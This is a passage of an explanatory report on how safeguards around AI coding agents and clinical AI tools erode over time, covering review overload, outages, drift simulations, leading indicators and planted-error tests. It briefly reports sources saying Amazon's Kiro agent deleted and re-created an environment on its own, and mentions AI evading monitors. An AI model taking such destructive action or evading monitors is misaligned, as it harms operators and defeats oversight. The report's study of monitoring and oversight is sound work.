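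Carlucci and colleagues used this model to derive four patterns by which safeguards could weaken without any part failing. These are candidate mechanisms that nobody has yet confirmed in operation. FRAM is designed for analysts who can watch people work, but the researchers had only public documents, which describe how work is supposed to happen. They used a language model to suggest patterns and discarded some, including one that the assumed safeguards made unrealistic. FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job properly, so the patterns don't cover an AI that deliberately evades its monitors.

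### Loosened safeguards and replaced models

The same pressures can loosen several safeguards together. Over months, managers grant exceptions to the agent's restrictions, analysts delete alarm rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable by itself. But suppose three independent safeguards each miss 10% of faults, so that 1 fault in 1,000 gets past all of them. If each loosens until it misses 20%, 8 in 1,000 do. Someone who audits only one safeguard would see that its misses had doubled, but not that eight times as many faults were getting past all three.

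There is good evidence that review is under pressure. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which announces a code review product, reports that code per Anthropic engineer grew 200% in a year and that review has become a bottleneck. The Decoder reports that by the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but that the real productivity gain is unclear.

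Figures on review time are weaker evidence. *The 2026 Agentic Coding Report Is Out*, a newsletter summary of industry data by rikngeek, reports that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests while review time rose by 91%. Reviewers may have been as careful as before if they spent that time reading, but if the pull requests were waiting in a queue, the figure shows only that reviewers had fallen behind.

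In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% said they now more often review code less thoroughly than they want to, while 19% said they do so less often. Bodkin and colleagues found that as output grew in leading open-source AI projects, people wrote fewer review comments per line of code, though cleaner code would also reduce comments. All this evidence concerns code review. To confirm the pattern, researchers would need dated records from one company showing that its permissions, alarms and reviews loosened over the same period. Companies also tighten some safeguards. In the Newman survey, 41% of respondents had used or seen a rule that authors check their own work before asking for a review.

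Asynchronous evolution also occurs when a company replaces the model behind its coding agent. The agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitor is still tuned to the old model.

A partial example comes from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026 after users complained that the company's coding tool had become worse. A new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write long messages, so engineers added an instruction to keep them short. Several weeks of testing found no problem. After the release, one test in a broader set showed that the instruction lowered scores by 3% for both the new model and its predecessor, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days. The original tests were too narrow for a change that the new model had prompted, but the example is only partial because the result was poorer answers, not dangerous behaviour that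 a monitor missed.

Two earlier changes to the same tool had also lowered its quality. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation.

### AI-written standards and explanations

Agents read the existing code before they write more, so any code a company accepts becomes an example for later work. AI-written code and tests gradually become the standard for judging new code, a pattern that Carlucci and colleagues call codebase saturation. If the hospital accepts the dose program, another agent may copy its assumption about kilograms into the discharge software. A later program that handles pounds correctly could then fail the tests because it conflicts with the other two.

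According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI wrote more than 80% of the code that the company's engineers added in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure covers only new code, and it does not show that the company's standards have changed. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed had seen AI repeat poor patterns from existing code, but programmers did this long before AI. Among survey respondents, 33% said code now breaks conventions more often and 34% said less often. Even a clear answer would not show whether standards have declined, because code can follow a convention that has itself become worse.

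In the remaining pattern, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code tends to check whether the code does what the explanation describes, and may not ask whether the code should do that. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. In the hospital, the phrase "per kilogram" in the explanation would match the code exactly, so the code would pass this check.

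The survey suggests that pull request descriptions have become fuller while authors understand their own changes less. Among respondents, 47% said missing context in descriptions had become less common, and 20% said it had become more common. Yet 49% said they more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, while 26% said they met them less often. AI-written descriptions would explain both results. These descriptions help reviewers, but they also contain more that can anchor reviewers' judgment.

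Other answers suggest that reviewers compensate, since 56% said they now put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem, while 15% disagreed. Researchers could measure how strong the anchoring is by giving reviewers the same faulty code, randomly including the AI's explanation for some of them, and comparing how many in each group find the fault.

### What caused the outages

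Outages are more concrete evidence than opinions, but companies and reporters often disagree about their causes. In December 2025, a disruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, affected one service in one region. The Financial Times attributed it to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper's unnamed sources said Kiro had decided on its own to delete and re-create an environment. Amazon blamed access controls that an employee had misconfigured, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand.

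The two accounts are compatible, because an agent can do damage only if someone has given it enough access. Amazon denied that AI was the cause, but it responded by requiring a second person's review before giving anyone access to live systems.

A run of outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026 led to a similar dispute. According to the Financial Times, as reported by Fortune (2026), an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

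This is the clearest link to AI that a company has acknowledged in these cases. Amazon still called the cause unrelated to AI, because its systems had let one team's error spread too far. But the advice could have contributed to the outage even if better safeguards would have contained it. An engineer who had checked the advice against a current source would have had a separate source of information, which an independent review needs.

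In November 2026, outages hit several American banks and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked them to badly implemented security patches. AI models had been finding flaws faster than engineers could safely fix them, and Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff with the repairs. This explanation comes from a senator's office and press reports of what bank executives told Congress, not from published investigations. If it is right, AI was good at finding flaws but overloaded the people who had to test the repairs.

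Other outages that week show why timing is poor evidence. Woodruff (2026) acknowledges in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with its failure. The bug came from a fix the company had released in July.

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers an industry report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. Even if this figure is accurate, it does not show that AI code is worse than human code. If each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, an organisation has an 80% chance of at least one outage after about 1,600 changes, whoever wrote them. A fair comparison would need outages per change for AI and human code of similar difficulty.

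### Faults that people miss

People also miss faults, and AI review catches some of them. One of the bugs behind the complaints about Anthropic's coding tool made the AI repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, so it seemed forgetful. The faulty change had passed several human and automated reviews, a range of tests, and use by the company's own staff. Anthropic later gave its AI reviewer the same change, along with the other code needed to understand it. The reviewer found the bug when using Opus 4.7 but not when using the older Opus 4.6.

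This is a single bug that the company chose after learning of it, and the result doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in normal use. It still shows that a better model with more information can find what people and earlier tools have missed. Whatever checks the banks used before had also missed the flaws that AI found in their software.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of the reviewers who answered said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. An AI reviewer can read every line of a long change at the end of a working day, when a person might skim it.

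But respondents who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. Fifty-four percent said AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least that often that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

How much an AI reviewer adds depends on what it can see and how it differs from the author. In the hospital, a reviewer that could open the clinic's records might well notice the impossible weights. A reviewer that used the same model as the author and saw only the code, the tests and the explanation would be much less likely to notice them. The hospital would also have to hold the release until someone had dealt with any warning.

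Bodkin and colleagues propose checking the people instead, through comprehension audits. Independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask those responsible to explain it without using AI to produce the answers. If they can't, the company pauses any release that depends on that work. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance.

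Such audits would restore some of the power to refuse, and people who expect questions may read more carefully. But the audits test whether people understand the work, and work that people understand can still be wrong. The hospital's developers could explain the dose program perfectly and still wrongly assume that every clinic uses kilograms.

### The comparison with earlier disasters

Companies that build AI also review their own safety, and Barkett and colleagues argued in September 2026 that these reviews are vulnerable too. They identify four mechanisms behind the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and the 737 MAX crashes, and find all four in AI companies:

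- production pressure, which makes safety work look like delay and leaves those who urge caution to prove that there is a danger;
- false assurance from prior success, when people treat a lack of disasters as evidence of safety;
- structural secrecy, when the division of work keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, even though nobody is hiding anything;
- erosion of independent oversight, when regulators come to rely on the companies they supervise.

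AI companies define, carry out and enforce many of the evaluations that are supposed to restrain them. Outsiders struggle to check the results because much of the necessary expertise comes from building the systems. A company could therefore complete every safety procedure and still drift toward failure.

Barkett and colleagues chose their three historical cases, all of which ended badly, because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They accept that the cases cannot show how often these mechanisms lead to disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in all five industries it covered, from rail to health care. This makes it more plausible that AI companies have the same problem, but it also makes the problem less useful as a warning sign. If most organisations in hazardous industries show these mechanisms and few have disasters, researchers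 need to know how strong the mechanisms must be before they become dangerous.

The comparison fits some mechanisms better than others. AI companies clearly compete commercially. Erosion of oversight fits less well, because Barkett and colleagues themselves describe AI governance as embryonic, and oversight that was never strong has had little chance to erode. Bodkin and colleagues also report that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving embedded outside auditors access to their work, a sign that oversight may be growing. Unlike NASA's engineers, who had a mature standard to depart from, AI companies are still writing theirs. This could make deviance harder to recognise, but it also makes it harder for a critic to show that any has occurred.

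Barkett and colleagues concede that AI companies are more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were, and that their own evidence has more than one explanation. A company that revises its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. To tell which, they suggest comparing the timing and direction of revisions with other events. Revisions should follow new safety findings if companies are learning, but should loosen the rules after competitive events, such as a rival's release, if companies are normalizing deviance. To keep hindsight out of the comparison, researchers would have to classify each revision as stricter or looser before looking at the events that led up to it.

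## Simulating drift: what stock-and-flow models show

Investigators worked backward from the Alaska Airlines and 737 MAX crashes. Researchers can also work forward, by writing rules for how an organisation changes from month to month and having a computer calculate the results. For risks that build up over years, they often use system dynamics, a method the engineer Jay Forrester developed at MIT.

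### Stocks, flows and delays

A stock is a quantity that can build up or drain over time, and a flow is the rate at which something adds to or takes from it. In the invented clinic, one stock is fallback capacity, the number of weekly appointments its clinicians could handle without the AI scribe. Practice and training add to it, while forgetting and departures reduce it. As long as losses exceed gains, capacity falls, even in months when nobody makes a new decision.

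Delays make the fall harder to stop. Suppose the capacity starts at 1,000 appointments and falls by 2% a month. The hospital wants to keep it above 800, but it drops to 785 in month 12. If managers measure it every month but training takes six months to work, it will reach 695 before it stops falling. If they measure it once a year, beginning in month 11, the first reading is 801, which looks acceptable. The second is 628, and the capacity falls to 557 by the time the training helps.

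A feedback loop exists when a change in a stock eventually affects the stock's own flows. In a balancing loop, the effect opposes the change, as when managers respond to low capacity with more training. In a reinforcing loop, the effect adds to the change, as when clinicians who have lost some skill use the scribe more and so get even less practice.

*A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (Marais, 2005), a doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised, attributes drift partly to what organisations can measure, as Dekker does. Organisations see performance in the short term, but safety only indirectly and over the long term. A stock-and-flow model can include both time scales, whereas a fault tree shows which faults could combine but not how fast the danger is growing.

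### The confidence trap

Bhardwaj and Akkermans (2024), in *The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices*, modelled how the operator of hazardous equipment and its regulator can drift toward disaster together. They argue that this does not require a corrupt or captured regulator, because the everyday demands of the work can produce too much cooperation. The equations are in a supplement, *Model documentation Confidence Trap Resubmission*. Most quantities run from 0 to 1, and the simulation covers ten years. It has five feedback loops, all of them balancing:

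- Learning from common failures. New equipment fails often, and engineers improve the safety rules after each failure. As failures become rare, there is less to learn from.
- Growing cooperation. With fewer failures, the regulator sees less risk, trusts the operator more and agrees to smaller safety buffers, for example by tolerating delayed maintenance. What remains of these buffers is the prevention capacity, *C*.
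- Drift in operations. The operator keeps trading safety for productivity until a disaster or a public outcry forces a review.
- Freezing of standards. The industry updates its standards more slowly as failures become rare, while new uses and materials make the old standards less relevant.
- Whistleblowing. When conditions become bad enough, someone inside the operator goes public, which raises the perceived risk and prompts the industry to re-examine its practices.

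The amount of safety that drift removes each month is

dr = ((Ps∗ − P) / Ps∗) × O / Td,

where Ps∗ is the productivity that society wants, P is the productivity the operator achieves, O is the safety of its operations, and Td is a delay that sets the pace. With Ps∗ = 1, P = 0.9, O = 0.7 and Td = 12 months, safety falls by 0.1 × 0.7 / 12, or about 0.006 a month. This is less than 1% of its current level, so a manager comparing one month with the next would hardly see it.

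Drift in operations would eventually stop if nothing else changed, because another flow pulls the operator's safety back toward the industry standard. If the standard stayed at 0.7 and productivity at 0.9, the two flows would cancel out when the operator's safety reached about 0.58. In the simulation the standard declines too, so the operator's safety can fall further.

In the model, the gap between ideal and actual safety is 1 − (operator's safety × industry standard). Both start at 0.7, which makes the gap 0.51. If each falls by a quarter, the gap reaches 0.72, the point at which someone blows the whistle. An auditor who looked only at the operator, or only at the standard, would see a much smaller decline.

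A quantity called the likelihood of a disaster, *L*, follows this gap with a delay of about two years. A disaster occurs when *L* exceeds *C*. Despite its name, *L* does not work like an ordinary probability, because the simulation involves no chance and the same settings always produce a disaster in the same month.

### Ten simulated years

In the main run, *L* rises for five years while *C* shrinks. Whistleblowing begins in month 52, but the industry's response is too weak, and a disaster follows around month 63. The industry then reviews its practices, and the operator becomes much safer. The pressure for reform fades after about 30 months, and safety later begins to erode again.

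To find out what could have prevented the disaster, Bhardwaj and Akkermans raised and lowered each of the twelve most influential constants by 10%. All 24 runs still ended in disaster, though its timing and size varied. Larger changes had more effect. Normal cooperation, the amount the industry regards as usual, is 0.5 in the main run. Cutting it to 0.4 still led to a disaster, but at 0.3 or less there was none in ten years.

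This is because, in the equations, prevention capacity moves toward 1 minus normal cooperation when trust is at its reference level of 0.8. That target is 0.5 in the main run and would be 0.7 if normal cooperation were 0.3. The 10% test lowered normal cooperation only to 0.45, so it is weak evidence about whether the disaster was avoidable.

Cooperation matters so much that the model can produce a disaster even if operations never decline. If the operator's safety and the industry standard both stayed at 0.7, *L* would still climb from zero to about 0.51 by month 120 as it gradually caught up with the gap that existed from the start. According to the model documentation, prevention capacity in a run with no disaster is 0.45 by then, below *L*. Drift in operations makes the disaster happen sooner, but the regulator's growing trust would be enough to cause one within the ten years.

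Bhardwaj and Akkermans conclude that cooperation should stay within a "Goldilocks range", neither too high nor too low. The documented equations support only the upper limit. Cooperation's only effect in them is to reduce prevention capacity, so a regulator can never cooperate too little. A real regulator who treated every operator as an opponent might lose access to information it needs.

Earlier whistleblowing also helped. When the researchers lowered the tipping point, the gap at which employees go public, in steps from 0.72, the disaster came later and was smaller. At 0.56 there was no disaster in ten years, but preventing it took six episodes of whistleblowing. The gap starts at 0.51, so employees would have to go public when conditions were only slightly worse than at the start. Prevention capacity kept shrinking meanwhile, because each episode restored only some of the regulator's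 caution.

In another run, lessons from common failures had twice as much effect on industry standards. This run also narrowly avoided a disaster, but at the end of the ten years *L* was 0.43 and *C* was 0.45 and still falling, so a slightly longer simulation might have ended differently. Combining three smaller changes worked better: normal cooperation at 0.2, the whistleblowing tipping point at 0.65, and lessons with one and a half times their usual effect. That run had no disaster and only one episode of whistleblowing, near the end.

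INSEAD Knowledge's *Can We Stop Giants From Failing Us?* describes a follow-up simulation that added companies so important that governments will not let them fail. Including them made disasters larger and more frequent. Making executives repay part of their earnings after a disaster reduced the problem, as did inspections by an independent auditor.

### Other simulations of drift

Morrison and Wears, a management scholar and an emergency physician, simulated Rasmussen's model. They merged his economic and workload boundaries into one, so that pressure for better performance pushes the work toward the safety boundary. Their simulated organisation ended up, as Rasmussen had described, at the edge of safe operation with a very high risk of catastrophe.

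Their model focuses on performance pressure, whereas the confidence trap depends heavily on a regulator's trust, so drift does not seem to depend on one set of equations. However, both pairs of researchers set out to reproduce the same pattern, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent discoveries would be.

Anyone who builds a stock-and-flow model has to decide which feedback loops to include, and STAMP can help them choose. *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation*, a paper on models for managing risk over time, bases a simulation's structure on the system's safety control structure. A team can also take the unsafe control actions from an STPA and simulate the effects of each over time.

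Helferich and Chatzimichailidou (2016), in *Modeling the Drift to Unsafe State*, applied this to a process for referring cancer patients to specialists. The hazard was that patients would wait too long. They used STPA to identify 50 unsafe control actions and simulated three of them: managers cut the number of specialists, doctors fail to send discharge letters, and doctors fail to send referral forms. They simulated all eight combinations, including one with no unsafe actions.

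At first, 50 specialists each see 20 patients a week, which matches the 1,000 weekly referrals. The managers then cut a tenth of the specialists for 50 weeks. The remaining 45 can see 900 patients a week, so the queue grows by 100 a week and reaches about 5,000. When the managers restore the posts, capacity again only matches demand, so the queue barely shrinks. To shorten it, the hospital needs more than the original 50. In the simulation, deaths among waiting patients create pressure to hire more specialists.

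Helferich and Chatzimichailidou found that the staff cuts in the simulation did more harm than the missing paperwork. They suggest prioritizing unsafe actions that cause trouble quickly and take a long time to recover from. Although STPA gives no likelihoods, a hospital could at least rank its scenarios this way. But most of the simulation's figures were assumptions, and the researchers call such models "illustrative, not predictive".

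### From regulators and operators to AI tools

A hospital that relies on AI could model four stocks: fallback capacity, clinicians' trust in the tools, the time they spend checking output, and skill. Fallback capacity corresponds roughly to prevention capacity, and clinicians' trust in the tools corresponds to the regulator's trust in the operator. Checking time changes gradually as habits change, much like the safety of operations.

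| Stock | What raises it | What lowers it | Data the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Practice without AI | Reliance on AI | Each clinician's results on randomly chosen cases without AI |
| Fallback capacity | Training, hiring, practice withdrawals | Departures, discarded templates | Appointments completed to standard with the tool off, and the time it takes to train staff |
| Checking time | Protected time, fewer tools | New tools, heavier workload | Minutes spent on each output, and minutes a careful check needs |
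| Trust | Months without a visible error | Errors that clinicians notice | Clinicians' estimates of the error rate, and the actual rate |

Fallback capacity has an advantage over the confidence trap's abstract scales because the hospital can count it. The clinic's final shortfall of 432 appointments a week is easy to interpret, but it is unclear what *L* exceeding *C* by 0.1 would mean in a real company.

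The translation also adds a reinforcing loop. In the confidence trap, failures become rare because engineers have learned to prevent them, but in the hospital, recorded errors can also become rare because clinicians check less carefully. Suppose a tool makes 20 errors in every 1,000 outputs. If clinicians catch 80% of them, they record 16. If they later trust the tool more and catch only 40%, they record 8, and the tool appears to make half as many errors as before. This may lead them to check even less carefully. To break the loop, the hospital needs an estimate of the error rate that does not depend on clinicians' routine checks.

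Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how skill changes along with the share of work that a person gives to AI. Practice builds skill, and skill fades when AI does the work. If the share is fixed at *p*, skill always settles at the same level,

(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + Δ*p*),

where Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. With half the work delegated and Δ = 2, this is a third of full skill.

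People usually adjust how much work they give to AI, and give it more when it seems to do better than they do. The model then has two stable outcomes. In one, people delegate nothing and keep their full skill, and in the other they delegate everything and lose it. Two people who start with nearly the same skill and habits can end up at opposite extremes. A better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely. Overestimating the AI does too, which is a reason to measure trust separately from accuracy. Real outcomes are probably less extreme. In a version of the model where people also learn from the AI's work, those who delegate everything keep some skill.

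Huang and Vishnoi also explain that testing this would require data on the share of work delegated, the AI's results on its own, and people's results without AI on randomly chosen tasks. Random selection matters because the tasks people choose to do themselves may be unusually easy for them, which would make their skill look higher than it is.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) examines whether an organisation could return to working without AI. In this model, people copy colleagues who are doing well. An expert's unaided work is worth 1, and AI-assisted work is worth *b*. In the simplest version, a population of experts takes up AI only if *b* is above 1. Once everyone has lost the skill, they return to unaided work only if *b* falls below a much lower threshold, about 0.32 in one example. A long enough period of low prices could therefore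 push a population of experts into using AI, and most would keep using it after prices rose again, even though they would once have done better without it.

The lower threshold depends on how fast people relearn a skill but not on how fast they lose it. A hospital that wants to know whether it could go back to working without AI should therefore measure how long retraining takes. Lambiotte also found that two populations with the same average skill and AI use can end up in opposite states, depending on who holds the skill. The hospital should therefore keep individual results as well as the average, and it will need safeguards so that clinicians do not fear the tests.

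### Why a simulation cannot set a date

Bhardwaj and Akkermans chose their model's constants to make it behave like the Alaska Airlines case, so the disaster it produces is not a successful prediction. The model has 43 constants, including three that only control the simulation's clock, and a researcher who could adjust that many numbers could get one disaster after about five years from many different mechanisms. The simulation does show that the five loops are enough to produce a disaster without a broken part or a reckless decision. It can't show that they caused the crash of flight 261, or that another organisation with the same loops will have an accident.

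The model also can't give a date or a probability. Month 63 depends on delays, such as 24 months for prevention capacity to adjust, which the model documentation describes as conjectures about what is feasible. Estimating a probability would require accident rates among similar organisations, which case studies of drift don't provide either.

Fitting a model to data does not always solve this problem. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, predict that human skill collapses abruptly once AI reaches a capability of about 0.85, where 1 is expert human performance. To estimate how fast skill fades, they used the Polish colonoscopy study, in which doctors' detection rate fell by 21%. A loss of 2% a week for 12 weeks reproduces this figure. But a freely chosen rate can reproduce any single decline, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates have "zero degrees of freedom".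 The estimate also assumes that AI caused the whole decline.

In a more demanding test, they also fitted their model to 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries, and it matched the scores well with only three adjustable numbers. However, they used internet adoption to represent how much thinking students handed over to technology, and much else changed in those countries' schools between 2003 and 2022. The threshold ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 as they varied their assumptions, so a hospital should not treat 0.85 as a safe limit for the tools it buys.

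These models are more useful for comparing policies. The hospital could run its own model with monthly and yearly measurements, or with faster and slower training, and see which change protects fallback capacity under a wide range of assumptions. If the answer depends on the forgetting rate, the hospital knows to measure that rate first.

To test the theory fairly, researchers would estimate the model's constants from one group of hospitals and then predict which clinics in another group will lose the most fallback capacity. They would have to publish the predictions in advance and include clinics that never have an accident. They should also check whether the model does better than a simple forecast in which every clinic loses the same percentage each year.

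## Detection: measuring a shrinking safety margin before an accident

A hospital that wants to simulate its own drift needs measurements. Many organisations judge safety mainly by counting accidents, but these counts are slow to reveal a rise in risk. Suppose the invented hospital averages one serious accident every five years, and the risk then triples. The chance that the next year passes without an accident is still 55%, compared with 82% if the risk had stayed the same, so managers can learn very little from one accident-free year about whether the risk has risen.

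Successful outcomes are no more informative, since a patient can go home unharmed whether the clinician read the discharge summary or only skimmed it. The hospital therefore needs leading indicators, measurements that show the safety margin shrinking before an accident.

### What incident databases leave out

AI incidents are rare, and public databases partly make up for this by collecting them from many organisations. But each entry covers a single event and usually a single system. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident as a harm or near harm "where an AI system is implicated". If a hurried clinician in the invented hospital signed a faulty discharge summary, the entry would probably name the discharge tool and leave out the five other tools that had used up the clinician's time.

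Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents from two such databases. They warn that harms that accumulate over time are unlikely to appear in either, because both define an incident as a single event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, has the same problem with slow harms such as growing dependence. Its coders also recorded only one main failure for each incident, so its totals count the failure closest to the harm and omit the earlier events that led to it.

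Incident records can also omit shared suppliers. In its main analysis, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) linked 1,901 incidents to the companies that provided or deployed the AI systems, but not to the suppliers of any underlying models. Two tools that failed because they ran on the same model could therefore look unrelated.

The databases also depend heavily on news coverage, so they tend to miss skipped checks that harmed nobody. The incidents they do include lack the activity logs and system details that investigators need to find causes, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). A hospital therefore can't use the databases to measure its own safety margin, but it can learn what has gone wrong elsewhere and add those hazards to its own analysis.

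### Monitoring what the safety case assumes

Industries have spent decades looking for indicators that work everywhere, such as a maintenance backlog or the number of small leaks, but *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) argues that they have made little progress. Collecting more data is not enough. NASA's shuttle programme was gathering 600 metrics a month just before it lost Columbia, and none helped predict the loss.

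Leveson proposes deriving leading indicators from the assumptions on which a particular system's safety depends. Every safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use, relies on such assumptions, though its writers may not have stated them. A leading indicator is a sign that one of these assumptions has failed or is close to failing.

Her main example is TCAS, a cockpit system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that air traffic would not exceed 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile for about 20 years. Many of the system's calculations depend on that figure, so someone has to keep checking that traffic stays below it.

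Other assumptions concerned people. If TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions, pilots were supposed to follow TCAS, and airlines were supposed to train them to do so. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after their pilots received conflicting instructions. One airline had long failed to give its pilots this training. The control centre was also supposed to have two controllers on duty, but for some time it had been working with fewer at night. Anyone who had checked either assumption before the collision could have found that it was false.

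For each indicator, Leveson recommends writing down the assumption, how to check it, when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. The hospital's list might begin like this.

| Assumption | Check | When | Action if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians have time to check every AI output | Time them on randomly chosen shifts | Monthly, and before each new tool | Suspend a tool or add staff |
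| Clinicians catch 90% of serious errors | Plant known errors | Monthly | Find the cause and reduce the workload meanwhile |
| The clinic can see every urgent patient without the scribe | Switch the scribe off | Twice a year | Stop adding appointments and retrain staff |
| The scribe is the version the hospital approved | Compare version numbers | Weekly | Test the new version before continuing to use it |

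The last column matters because organisations often fail to act on warnings. In 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released toxic gas in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. An audit two years earlier had recorded most of the problems that led directly to the release, including leaking valves and bad pressure gauges, but the company did not make sure anyone corrected them. Leveson notes that people tend to avoid evidence that is stressful or conflicts with their other goals. Managers can reduce this tendency by agreeing on the response to a warning before they know whom it will inconvenience.

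Leveson lists an assumption if it could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely it is to fail. This avoids relying on poor probability estimates, but it produces a long list. An analysis of NASA's safety organisation after the Columbia accident found 250 risks, although most did not need continual monitoring.

Evidence that the approach works is limited. Researchers used a related method at a drinking water plant and identified 43 warning signs, 37 of which the operators had not been using. The plant adopted 14. This shows that the method can find signs that experienced staff consider worth watching, but not that the plant became safer. Leveson accepts that her experience with TCAS is not scientific proof that the approach is practical.

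### Measures for AI oversight

Carlucci and colleagues suggest several measures that could show companies using AI coding agents whether their safeguards are weakening in normal use. One compares the volume of AI output with reviewers' capacity. The invented hospital can calculate this by dividing the minutes of checking needed by the minutes available. The ratio is 0.8 with three tools, 1.07 with four and 1.6 with six. Above 1, clinicians must be rushing or skipping something.

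A count of outputs can mislead because some tools need much more review than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two AI systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases with one system and 29.6% with the other. The hospital therefore has to measure checking time separately for each tool.

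Carlucci and colleagues also recommend sampling the quality of reviews. For example, a senior clinician could re-examine 50 randomly chosen summaries that reviewers had already signed and count the errors they missed. Asking the reviewers how well they had checked would be less useful. In an experiment cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people who supervised a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible symptoms. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

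Another measure is the time from an alert to an intervention. It is useful only when compared with how quickly harm can occur. If an agent can delete a database in two minutes, a team that cuts its response time from 30 minutes to 10 has improved but is still too slow.

The remaining measure is the number and age of open exceptions, which are permissions to bypass a rule, such as a restriction on what an agent may access. Suppose a company grants five exceptions a month and closes each after two months, so about ten are open at any time. If it stops closing them, about 70 will be open a year later, but a manager who sees only new exceptions will still see five a month.

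Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue for reading such measures together. They want to track what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight an AI company's research needs and how much it gets. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions and its output also contained more defects, they would be more concerned than if only one of these had changed. They consider records of staff time and of AI permissions among the easiest measures to start with. Reviewing how well past oversight worked takes the most effort but provides the most direct evidence. A company that collects only the easiest measures may not learn what its reviewers missed.

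Publishing everything would also be risky, because a list of gaps in monitoring would help an attacker. Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give the full figures to a designated auditor in confidence.

### Planting known errors

The most direct way to find out whether people catch errors is to plant some. Airports have long tested security officers this way because real bombs are too rare to show how well officers detect them. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Officers press a button when they see a threat and immediately learn whether the software planted it. The planted images also help keep officers alert, since people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

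In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. They compared the officers' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the item in a covert test.

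However, officers caught 79% of the real items and a larger share of the planted images. The scores are therefore better for comparing officers or tracking changes over time than for estimating how many real threats get through.

Scoring an individual officer reliably also takes many planted images. With about 100 images per officer, roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers, and the rest was chance. In the last six months of the study, the same reliability required 189 images, because average scores had risen and officers differed less. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the officers had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images.

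A further weakness is that the images can look unrealistic. Officers in an earlier study judged about a third of them unrealistic, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that such images could undermine the method. A hospital could avoid this by planting copies of mistakes its own tools have made.

The hospital would also have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient. At the airport, the software removes the false image as soon as the officer responds, and the officer then inspects the real bag. The hospital's software would have to hold back any document with a planted error, even after a clinician had signed it. Checking these documents also takes clinicians' time, which is already short. If each document takes two minutes, checking 100 a month takes 200 minutes.

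### Noticing a small decline

Suppose the hospital plants 100 errors a month and its clinicians normally catch 90% of them. The monthly catch rate will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. To avoid reacting to chance, managers might investigate only when the rate falls below 81%, which is three standard deviations below normal.

The clinicians then become busier, and their true catch rate falls to 86%. They now miss 14 errors in every 100 instead of 10, a 40% increase. But each month's result has only about a 5% chance of being below 81%, so managers could easily wait more than a year for an alarm.

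An exponentially weighted moving average uses earlier months as well. Each month, the hospital calculates

new average = 0.2 × this month's result + 0.8 × previous average.

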